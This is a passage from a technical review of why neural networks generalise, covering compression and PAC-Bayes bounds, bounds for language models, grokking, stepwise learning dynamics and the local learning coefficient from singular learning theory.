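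Here h is a hypothesis, a single function such as a trained network. R(h) is its expected error on new data, and R̂(h) is its average error on n training examples drawn independently from the same source. Δ is the width of the range in which the error can lie. P(h) is a weight chosen for each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the weights sum to at most 1. δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and the logarithms are natural.

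The proof starts with one hypothesis chosen in advance, for which the probability that the expected error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). If each hypothesis h is allowed a failure probability of δ·P(h), these probabilities sum to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives the second term of the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound then holds for all hypotheses at once, including the one training finds.

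Suppose a file of C bits describes a network in a code fixed beforehand. If the network is given a weight P(h) of about 2^(−C), then log 1/P(h) is about 0.69C. For a network that compresses to 10⁶ bits, with 10⁷ independent examples and an error between 0 and 1, the gap is at most √(693,000 / 20,000,000), or about 0.19. The risk δ hardly matters, since a δ of 5% adds only 3 to the 693,000. The number of parameters does not appear in the calculation, so even a billion parameters do not loosen the bound if the trained network compresses to a small file.

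On random labels, this bound becomes useless, as it should. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound allows a gap of 1.07, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 1. More data would not help, because the number of bits would grow in proportion. For the real CIFAR-10 labels, Wilson cites a 2022 bound that limits the test error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

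PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single network to a probability distribution over networks. They measure complexity as the amount of information needed to specify that distribution. If a parameter can vary without much effect on the predictions, its exact value does not need to be recorded, so less information is needed. The local learning coefficient is another measure of this kind of compressibility.

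### Why simple solutions should work

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a solution simple doesn't explain why it generalises. Simplicity depends on the language of description, since any function can have a short description in some code. Even the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of simplicity. The curve sin(αx) has one parameter, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which it can fit any labelling, given the right α. Counting the bits needed to specify α deals with this case, because fitting more labels takes more digits, but the count still depends on the choice of code.

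The countable hypothesis bound holds for any code chosen in advance. But Sterkenburg and colleagues note that such bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also have short descriptions in that code, which depends on the data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise treats finding a simplicity bias as only a starting point for an explanation.

The objection shows that the explanation needs a claim about the world, though it doesn't weaken the guarantee for a network already trained and compressed. Wilson makes such a claim, citing evidence that both neural networks and real data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people may create some of this simplicity through how they collect and label data. Either way, the preference for simplicity works on photographs of cats because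 the pattern has a short description, and it fails on random labels because they have no such pattern.

### How training finds them

Another objection is that the bounds apply to a network however its parameters were chosen, so they do not explain how training finds a simple solution. Wilson replies that training doesn't need a clever search method, because solutions that generalise take up far more of the parameter space than solutions that only memorise. On this view, adding parameters increases the share of good solutions, so larger networks can be both more flexible and more strongly biased towards simplicity. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted the data, and found that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

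*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this claim for a network of width W and depth D whose parameters are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the large network's error on new data is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants.

This is because a large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. Roughly speaking, each layer needs particular values only for the wW connections into the w useful neurons, and the rest of its W² connections can vary freely. If W is 1,000, w is 10 and there are ten layers, about 100,000 of the 10 million connections matter. The theorem assumes that a small network can explain the data, which again assumes that the world is simple in the right way.

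Experiments only partly support Wilson. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small image classifiers whose weights are all either +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate the accuracy of a typical network among all those that fit the training data. The table compares this accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent, for the simplest of their three network designs.

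| Training images | Digits: typical fitting network | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical fitting network | Clothing: gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Typical networks that fit the training data score far above the 10% expected from guessing on new data, so the architecture alone explains much of their generalisation. Networks trained by gradient descent score higher still, by 30 points with 30 training images of digits and by about 14 points with 600. This advantage shrank in most comparisons as the training data increased, though in a deeper network it grew on digits between 300 and 600 images.

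Pakman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 training examples, found random sampling clearly worse than gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used much larger data sets and found that typical networks that fit the data often matched or beat trained ones. Nobody has made this comparison for a language model, so we don't know how much the training method contributes to generalisation there.

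### Are language models overparameterised?

The photograph classifiers had about 33 parameters for every training example. A language model of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law recommends for a given amount of computation has only about one parameter for every 20 tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 0.8 bits, or 0.55 nats, of storage per token, so pure memorisation could lower the training loss by at most about 0.55 nats per token. Such a model can memorise many passages but not its whole training set, so it is not overparameterised in the usual sense. Models trained on more text per parameter are further from being overparameterised.

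The countable hypothesis bound requires independent examples, and tokens within a document are not independent, so the examples should be whole documents rather than tokens. If each document had 5,000 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens would see 28 million documents and have 250 parameters for each one. Researchers must compress such a model enormously to obtain a useful guarantee.

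In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first such bounds. They started from random weights, which a short seed can specify, and trained a small set of numbers that adjusted those weights, so the compressed file only had to record these numbers. They also mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions, because the bound requires the loss to have a limited range, and the loss on a single token can otherwise be arbitrarily large.

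For a model with 124 million parameters, the guaranteed loss was 8.4 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for guessing. This proved that the model had learned something that applied beyond its training documents, but not much. The compressed model's actual loss on new text was 7.3, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. An ordinary model of the same design had a loss of 3.0, but its guarantee was 49 nats, far worse than guessing. Larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had slightly better guarantees than the smallest one.

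A later bound works token by token and needs much less compression. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used checkpoints saved when each model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They left out the largest model because it failed to compress properly.

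Their bound on the gap depends on three quantities:

- the number of parameters per token, multiplied by the number of bits stored for each parameter;
- the loss variation, which measures how widely the loss on individual tokens departs from what the model itself expects;
- the quantisation gap, the increase in loss when the parameters are rounded to a few bits.

If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, b the number of bits per parameter and V the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, the bound is approximately

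gap ≤ C·log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap, where C = (N/D)·b·log 2

Σ is the loss variation, and √(2C) is the penalty for mixing in some random guessing. Finzi and colleagues give an example with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, so C is about 1/9 and log V is about 11. The four terms are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, totalling about 1.8 nats. They measured a loss variation nearer 0.3 than the assumed 0.1 in the larger models, but this adds less than 0.1 to the total.

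The training loss is about 2 nats, so the loss on new tokens is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats. In perplexity, this is about 7 on the training text and at most 45 on new tokens, compared with 50,000 for guessing. The guarantee is meaningful but loose, and it applies to the rounded and smoothed version of the model.

The bound tightens for larger models even though the ratio of parameters to tokens stays the same. The loss variation fell with size towards a floor of about 0.27, and rounding to 4 bits did less damage to larger models. But these terms are small, and the two that make up most of the bound, C·log V and √(2C), do not shrink as long as every parameter takes 4 bits.

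Finzi and colleagues measured the information in a model by how much its loss fell during training. If a sender and a receiver train identical copies of the model on a text as it is sent, the total loss during training is the length of the message. The final model's total loss on the same text is the length the message would have if both sides already had the trained model. The difference between the two lengths is an upper limit on the information the model has absorbed.

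The information stored in the model grows more slowly than the training text, because each new token adds less information than earlier ones did. According to the scaling law, it grows roughly as D^0.63, where D is the number of training tokens, so ten times as much text puts only about 4.3 times as much information into the model. At the sizes of the Pythia models, this method gives a looser bound on the stored information than counting 4 bits per parameter, but it should become the tighter bound at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument takes the scaling law as given, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why training follows it.

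### What this predicts about abilities

The token-by-token bound covers only how well the model would predict other tokens that could have followed the contexts in the training text. It does not cover performance on new kinds of prompt.

Within those limits, the bound concerns only the average loss. In the earlier example of three-digit sums, learning to add lowered the loss by 0.000003 nats. A gap of 1.8 nats is 600,000 times as large, so a model that can add and one that can't may satisfy the same bound. Because the bound tightens smoothly with size, it also gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular size.

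The preference for simple solutions, unlike the bounds, suggests something about abilities. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of their sums would take about 9 million bits. Suppose a network could encode the rule for addition in 10,000 bits. Memorising sums one at a time, at about 11 bits each, takes more bits than the rule once the training text contains more than about 900 different sums. A learner biased towards short solutions should then switch to the rule. This would explain why a network can do sums it has never seen, and why it needs a minimum number of examples first.

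Nobody knows how long the rule is in a real model, so this reasoning can't yet predict how many examples the model needs. It also doesn't explain why only some of Zhao and colleagues' equally large networks learned to add longer numbers, since the shortest solution was the same for all of them. Whether and when a network reaches that solution depends on the path that training takes.

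## Why does learning come in steps, and why can generalisation arrive late?

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation has to start from the training process. It would describe how the parameters move during training and how the structure of the data affects that movement. They call this programme "learning mechanics", by analogy with the physics of moving objects. Its researchers try to predict what typically happens instead of proving bounds on the worst case.

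Researchers choose the architecture, the data and the update rule, and they can record every weight at every step of training. Training is still hard to analyse because so many parameters influence one another. Much of the research therefore relies on simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, and on limits, such as infinitely wide layers, in which the behaviour of individual neurons stops mattering.

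### Lazy and rich training

If training moves the parameters θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the network's output on an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each parameter. When the approximation holds throughout training, the network is in the lazy regime. The sensitivities then act as fixed features. The random starting weights determine these features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts, as in linear regression.

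The neural tangent kernel summarises these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose the output on a training example x′ is too low by e. A gradient step of size η moves the parameters by ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), which raises the output on any other input x by ηeK(x, x′). The kernel K therefore measures how much learning about one input affects the output on another. It stays the same throughout lazy training, so theorists can calculate quite accurately how well a lazy network will perform on new data.

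Very wide networks train lazily if their starting weights are scaled down by the square root of the width, as is usual. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many that together they change the output a great deal. If the final layer is instead scaled down by the width itself, the weights have to move further, and the network enters the rich regime, where its internal representations adapt to the data.

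Multiplying the output by a constant has a similar effect in a network of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons' weights, but with a multiplier of 30 they hardly moved, although the loss fell.

A lazy network can use only the features it started with. A lazily trained OthelloGPT could have used a representation of the board only if its random starting weights happened to provide one. Fixed features can also greatly increase the number of examples a network needs. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, note that a lazy network needs about D^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D inputs, while a network that learns features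 can manage with about D. For a quadratic in 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants.

### Why learning comes in steps

Stepwise learning appears even in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how such networks learn. The output is a linear function of the input, but the weights of successive layers multiply one another, so training is far from linear.

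Take one component of a task, meaning a pattern in the input that predicts a pattern in the output. Its strength s is how strongly the two go together in the training data. A network with two layers has one weight for this component in each layer, a and b, so it has learned the strength u = ab. If the loss is ½(s − ab)², gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. The speed at which each weight changes is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

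τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution, for a starting value u₀, is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Setting u to s/2 shows that the network has learned half the component at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The table gives the times at which the network has learned 10%, 50% and 90% of a component when u₀ is 0.001.

| Strength of the component | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
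| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4τ | 3.5τ | 4.6τ |
| 0.3 | 5.8τ | 9.5τ | 13τ |
| 0.1 | 12τ | 23τ | 34τ |

A single-layer network's weight, by contrast, starts changing at once, and the network has learned half of each component at 0.69τ, whatever that component's strength.

Suppose a task has only two components, of strength 1 and 0.1. The loss starts at 0.505, falls to about 0.005 as the network learns the strong component, and then stays almost level until the network begins to learn the weak one quickly. These plateaus occur near saddle points, where the loss is flat but slopes downwards further away in some direction. The network starts near one saddle, with all weights close to zero, and comes near another when it has learned only the strong component. Researchers call this movement from plateau to plateau saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

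The exact solution requires that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights are small and already aligned with the components. Simon and colleagues report that non-linear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. This order may help generalisation, because a network can learn the strong patterns before it fits the weaker, noisy ones.

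*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the S-shaped curve on a non-linear network. The network had to learn many separate skills, each of which involved telling whether certain bits of the input contained an odd or even number of ones. Some skills appeared much more often than others in the training data, and the more frequent skills were expected to grow faster. A simple linear model, calibrated on the most frequent skill, predicted fairly well when the network would acquire the others as training time, data or network size increased. But because the linear model had the skills built in as features, it could predict when a network would learn a known skill but not explain how the network discovered it.

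The linear theory also suggests that differences in starting weights between random seeds can decide whether an ability appears before training ends. In a run that stops at 20τ, the network will have learned 86%, 36% or 5% of a component of strength 0.1 if u₀ was 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 respectively. Consistent with this, Baherwani and colleagues found that the training step at which Pythia models acquired an ability varied with the seed. But all these linear networks would learn the component with enough time, so the theory can't explain why some of Zhao and colleagues' networks seem to have settled on a method that fails on longer sums.

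Deep linear networks are sometimes used to draw conclusions about far larger models. TechCentral reports on work at the University of the Witwatersrand in which such networks learned an artificial language from one another over several generations. Only those with enough layers developed structured, compositional behaviour. The researchers relate this to the abilities language models gain with scale, but the connection is an analogy because they studied deep linear networks, not language models.

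### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues reported another kind of delay, besides steps in the training loss, in their 2022 paper *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of the table for an arithmetic operation such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The networks soon answered all the training questions correctly but did no better than guessing on the rest of the table. In some runs, they learned to answer the remaining questions only after training for about a thousand times as long.

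Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that one such network had learned for addition modulo 113. The network represents each number a by angles of the form 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. It uses the standard identities for sines and cosines to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

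cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. When c is one more than the right answer, the term for k = 1 is still 0.998, but the term for k = 40 is −0.61. Adding the terms for several values of k therefore makes the right answer stand out.

This circuit grew gradually, mostly before test accuracy rose. For a while, the network contained both the circuit and memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the memorised answers faded. Training accuracy did not show these gradual changes because it was already perfect.

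### From lazy to rich

Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a network that starts out "lazy", meaning that it first fits the training examples with the features its starting weights provide. If these features suit the task poorly, the fit doesn't carry over to new examples. But the features keep changing slowly, and the network generalises once they match the task.

They demonstrated this with a two-layer network learning the square of an unknown combination of its inputs. By the earlier estimate for 100 inputs, around 1,000 training examples are too few for a lazy network to generalise but enough for one that learns features. With far more data, training and test loss would fall together, and with far less, the network would never generalise. Increasing the output multiplier, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss,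 and reducing it removed the delay.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, applied a similar argument to modular addition. They proved that early in training, while the kernel approximation holds, a broad class of networks can't generalise unless they are trained on at least a fixed fraction of all possible sums. Networks that learn features can generalise from substantially fewer. In their experiments, two-layer networks and simple transformers left the lazy regime only after overfitting.

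### The cheaper circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Even after a network gets every training answer right, larger output scores still lower the ordinary loss because they make the answers more confident. Weight decay, however, favours smaller weights. The total loss is therefore lowest when the network relies on whichever circuit produces large scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

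Memorising each additional example requires larger weights, while a general method can handle any number of examples with weights of the same size. The general circuit is therefore more efficient once the data set exceeds some critical size. This argument resembles the earlier comparison between a table of sums and a rule, with the size of the weights replacing the number of bits. For grokking to occur, the general circuit must also be slower to learn. The network then memorises first and later shifts to the general circuit, which lowers the penalty on large weights without making the training answers worse.

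A small simulation with two ready-made circuits showed that both conditions matter. When the general circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, test loss fell from the start.

Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two behaviours before anyone had reported them, which is rare in this field. First, if a network that has already grokked continues training on a data set below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, so test performance should collapse. They observed this and called it ungrokking. Second, neither circuit has a clear advantage close to the critical size, so some networks should improve late but only partially. They found such networks, including one that reached a test accuracy of 83%.

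### Slow directions in the kernel

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, look at the network's outputs instead of its weights. A direction, in their account, is a pattern of changes across all the training outputs, such as raising some answers while lowering others. With a fixed kernel, the share of a direction that a network has learned by time t is

1 − exp(−tσ²/n)

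where n is the number of training examples and σ² is how strongly the kernel responds to that direction. If σ² is a hundred times smaller, learning takes a hundred times as long.

Litman and Guo use "signal channel" for the directions in which training has reduced the loss, and "reservoir" for the directions it has not moved at all. They prove that whatever remains in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for new inputs, so noise that ends up there is harmless. This is how they explain benign overfitting. Grokking happens when part of the true pattern starts in the reservoir and enters the signal channel late. In a network that learns features, the kernel changes during training, and this can move that part of the pattern into the signal channel.

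They also explain why noise inside the signal channel does limited damage. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in nearly every batch of examples, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. Random fluctuations partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, a consistent push grows to 10,000 times its one-step size, while a random push grows to about 100 times.

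Generalisation can arrive late even if the features never change. Suppose a linear model must learn two weights, each with a true value of 1. One is for a common feature with a variance of 1 in the training examples, and the other is for a rare feature with a variance of only 0.01. Gradient descent corrects each weight at a rate proportional to its feature's variance. The training loss falls to 1% of its starting value after about 3.6 units of time, when the model has learned only 3.5% of the rare feature's weight. If both features are equally common in new examples, the test loss takes about 200 units to fall to 1% of its starting value.

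*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves that such delays can be arbitrarily long without any change in features. It also constructs cases in which test accuracy rises from 0 to 100% within an arbitrarily short time while the test loss barely changes. Nearly all the test cases can cross the threshold for a correct answer at about the same time, as in the jumps with model size that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described.

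In Amir's results, the same training run can generalise to one kind of test and fail on another, so one can't tell from the course of training alone whether or when a network will generalise. A theory also has to specify which new examples the network is tested on and how its learning carries over to them.

### Which explanation is right?

The explanations overlap, but some experiments separate them. The table compares what each leads one to expect.

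| Experiment | Lazy-to-rich account | Efficiency account | Slow directions with fixed features | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train without weight decay | Grokking can occur | No reason for grokking | Grokking can occur | Kumar and colleagues found grokking, with weights that grew |
| Increase the output multiplier | Longer delay | No specific prediction | Same ratio between the times at which training and test loss fall | Kumar and colleagues found a longer delay |
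| Continue training on a much smaller data set | No specific prediction | Test performance collapses below a critical size | No specific prediction | Varma and colleagues found the collapse |
| Keep the features fixed | No grokking | No specific prediction | Grokking can occur | Grokking occurs in some linear models |

Grokking does occur in models with fixed features. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) extends the search to other learning methods, including Gaussian processes, and notes that no theory of the time could explain grokking there. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression. A long delay before generalisation therefore doesn't require a change of features or a competition between circuits.

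For modular arithmetic, the evidence favours a change of features. Adjusting the output multiplier made grokking gradually disappear in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. If the features had stayed fixed, a larger multiplier would have sped up learning in all directions equally. Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem also supports a change of features, but not conclusively. It doesn't exclude a lazy network that generalises after training on a large enough fraction of the table, and many grokking experiments train on a quarter or more.

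Weight decay has a more limited role than the efficiency account suggests: grokking occurs without it, so it can't be the general cause. Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier researchers linked grokking to large starting weights because large weights make training lazier. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slower move to the rich solution that weight decay triggers or speeds up. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) treats the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

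None of this undermines the ungrokking result. The lazy-to-rich account explains why a general solution takes so long to form, but not why a network would abandon one it has already found, which the efficiency account does explain. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process when weight decay is present.

In a practical test, Litman and Guo changed a standard optimiser so that it updates a weight only when the examples in a batch push it consistently enough in one direction. A transformer trained on a quarter of the table for division modulo 97 then reached 95% test accuracy at step 5,950 instead of step 29,450. This supports the idea that noisy updates prolong the delay. But suppressing the updates that serve only to memorise would also help under the other two accounts, so the test doesn't show which account is right.

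Their theory is also mainly useful for explaining a training run after it is over. In one feature-learning network, they used it to calculate the change in test outputs from the change in training outputs, and the result had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual change. The network was far from lazy, as its kernel had changed by up to 4.8 times its original size. But the calculation uses the path that training took, which isn't known in advance.

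Longer training doesn't always lead to generalisation. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes transformers that reached about 98% accuracy on familiar additions and subtractions but scored 0% on a held-out combination of 5 and 7, even after extended training. The efficiency account would predict this result if the training set was below the critical size, but the experiment doesn't show that it was.

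### What language models learn first

A language model usually reads most of its training text only once, so there is no clear moment when it has fitted the data but not yet generalised. Researchers can still check the order in which it learns. The simplest statistics of text are the frequencies of single tokens, followed by those of pairs, triples and longer sequences, known as n-grams.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) tested networks on artificial data that shared only the simpler statistics of the training data. The networks did well on this data early in training but lost the ability later. Language models showed the same tendency. A model that has learned only which tokens tend to follow which can predict text generated from pair frequencies well. Once it has learned to rely on longer contexts, it predicts such text less well, because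 the text lacks the longer-range connections the model now uses.

The order seems to hold across very different models. Michaelov and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As training went on, the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of longer and longer n-grams. Three quantities could account for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common the word is, its n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context.

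This regularity is strong, but it concerns ordinary words in ordinary text. Like the average loss, it could miss a rare ability such as addition.

The progression from simple to complex statistics resembles the behaviour of a deep linear network, but so far this is only an analogy. In the linear network, each component has a measurable strength, and a formula gives the time when the network learns it. Neither study derives the order of n-grams from the equations of training or predicts when a model will move from pairs to triples. Long n-grams are both rarer and more complex than short ones, so the order alone doesn't show which property causes the model to learn them later.

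### Looking for grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a released language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten copies of the model saved at equal intervals during pretraining. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each copy to follow instructions and then tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

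Different texts reached a low loss at different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many texts in the same field had done so. Li and colleagues then paired groups of training texts with similar test questions. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the training texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that took longer to learn. They call this "local" grokking because it happens at different times for different data.

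OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the subnetworks in every layer. Li and colleagues also found that after the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took through the model continued to become more alike. They interpret this as a shift from handling each text separately to using shared knowledge.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's loss on a text can be low before it has read that text, because it reads nearly all its text only once. This is a form of generalisation, so calling such a text "memorised" is misleading. They also grouped the test questions by the point after which the model's answers stayed correct, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that point. This may explain much of the apparent suddenness.

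Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the extra training before each test makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining, and that there was no held-out set comparable to the one in the original grokking experiments.

They designed their own grammar experiment, in which a model had to give a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". For each pair, they identified the phrase that determines which sentence is correct, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They treated the pair as the equivalent of a training example if either version of the phrase occurred in the model's training text, and as the equivalent of a test example if neither did.

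Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens of web text. They ran the 60-million-parameter model with three seeds. On five grammatical tests, it reached 80% accuracy on unseen phrases 100 to 900 steps later than on phrases it had seen. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced delays as long. A sixth test showed no delay.

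The loss on web text fell smoothly over the same period and did not show when the model acquired each rule. On most tests, the difference in log-probability between the correct and incorrect sentences also grew while accuracy was rising, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the improvement. Where one word must agree with another, the attention from the first to the second increased mainly in a few attention heads, which differed from rule to rule.

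This is better evidence of delayed generalisation in pretraining, but the delay differs from classic grokking. The models had not fitted their training data when the delay began, and it lasted hundreds of steps rather than many passes through the same examples. Muckatira and colleagues point out that the models may also have been trained on other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule.

Word frequency is another possible explanation. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens of web text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model may learn to handle common words earlier. Dividing the pairs at random doesn't rule this out. A stricter test would compare seen and unseen phrases made of equally common words, or remove chosen phrases from the training text.

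### From grokking to emergent abilities

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain all three phenomena by the competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Varma and colleagues had considered how the outcome depends on the amount of data. Huang and colleagues also considered the size of the network, and distinguished four patterns of training that depend on both data and size. They derived two predictions about when double descent should occur, and their experiments confirmed both.

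To connect this with emergent abilities, they trained networks on an arithmetic task together with material that could only be memorised. Small networks failed to generalise on the arithmetic and sufficiently large ones succeeded, as happens with emergent abilities. This links grokking to model size more directly than the other explanations do, since those mainly concern what happens during a single training run.

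The experiment shows that competition between circuits can produce a threshold in model size, but not whether it produces the thresholds seen in language models. Huang and colleagues' networks were small and saw the same examples many times, unlike a language model in pretraining. To test the explanation directly for an ability such as three-digit addition, researchers would have to find both a memorising and a general circuit in models of several sizes, and show that the general one takes over at the size where the ability appears.

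## Can the geometry of the loss show when an ability forms?

Researchers have to know which circuits to look for before they can explain grokking by competition between circuits. They don't need to know this to use a measurement from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. The measurement describes how tightly the data constrain the parameters around a trained solution. It should rise when a network acquires an ability, because more of the weights may then need particular values.

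### Counting the directions that matter

A neural network can compute the same function with many different parameter settings. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. In a common type of network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves every output unchanged. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy "singular".

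The two-parameter loss (u + v)² is zero whenever v = −u, so the best settings form a line. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip along that line, with a width proportional to √ε. Within any bounded region, the strip's area is therefore proportional to ε^½. If the loss is u² + v² instead, there is only one best setting, and the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε.

In general, the volume of settings within ε of the minimum loss shrinks like ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. It is called the local learning coefficient when measured around a particular trained solution. Each independent direction in which the loss rises with the square of distance adds 1/2, so λ is d/2 when the data determine all d parameters. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, and one in which the loss rises only with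 the fourth power of distance adds 1/4.

Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) points out that λ is therefore also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss. PAC-Bayes bounds use a similar idea.

### Why a better solution can take over suddenly

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian inference, which gives every parameter setting a probability weight instead of choosing one setting. After n training examples, a setting's weight is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on those examples. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

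Consider the region around a solution with loss L. Settings whose loss is higher by less than about 1/n keep most of their weight, and they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is then roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy. With few examples, that region can contain a simple solution despite its higher loss. As the number of examples increases, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so the posterior eventually shifts to a more accurate solution, even if its λ is larger.

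Suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the simple one's and its λ is 10 higher. The complex solution takes over when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about n = 9,100.

| Training examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the complex solution's extra λ | Posterior odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91.2 | About even |
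| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | 2,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

Increasing the data by a quarter reverses an overwhelming preference for one solution over the other, although neither solution has changed. The formula omits smaller terms that can change the n at which this switch happens.

The same calculation suggests why rare abilities might form late. In the earlier example, learning three-digit addition lowered the average loss by 0.000003 nats. If it also raised λ by 10, and if each token counted as an independent example, the switch would come at about 60 million tokens. For a skill that lowered the loss ten times as much, the switch would come at about 5 million tokens. The 10 is invented, because nobody can yet calculate how much a given ability will add to λ before a model has learned it.

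Watanabe showed that the coefficient also governs generalisation, since a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n after n training examples. If a model has a million parameters and the data fully determine all of them, λ is 500,000, so the excess loss after 10 million examples is about 0.05 nats. If λ is 5,000, the excess loss after the same number of examples is about 0.0005 nats, however many parameters the model has.

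When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this to grokking and derives formulas for λ in small networks, for lazy solutions and for solutions that use learned features.

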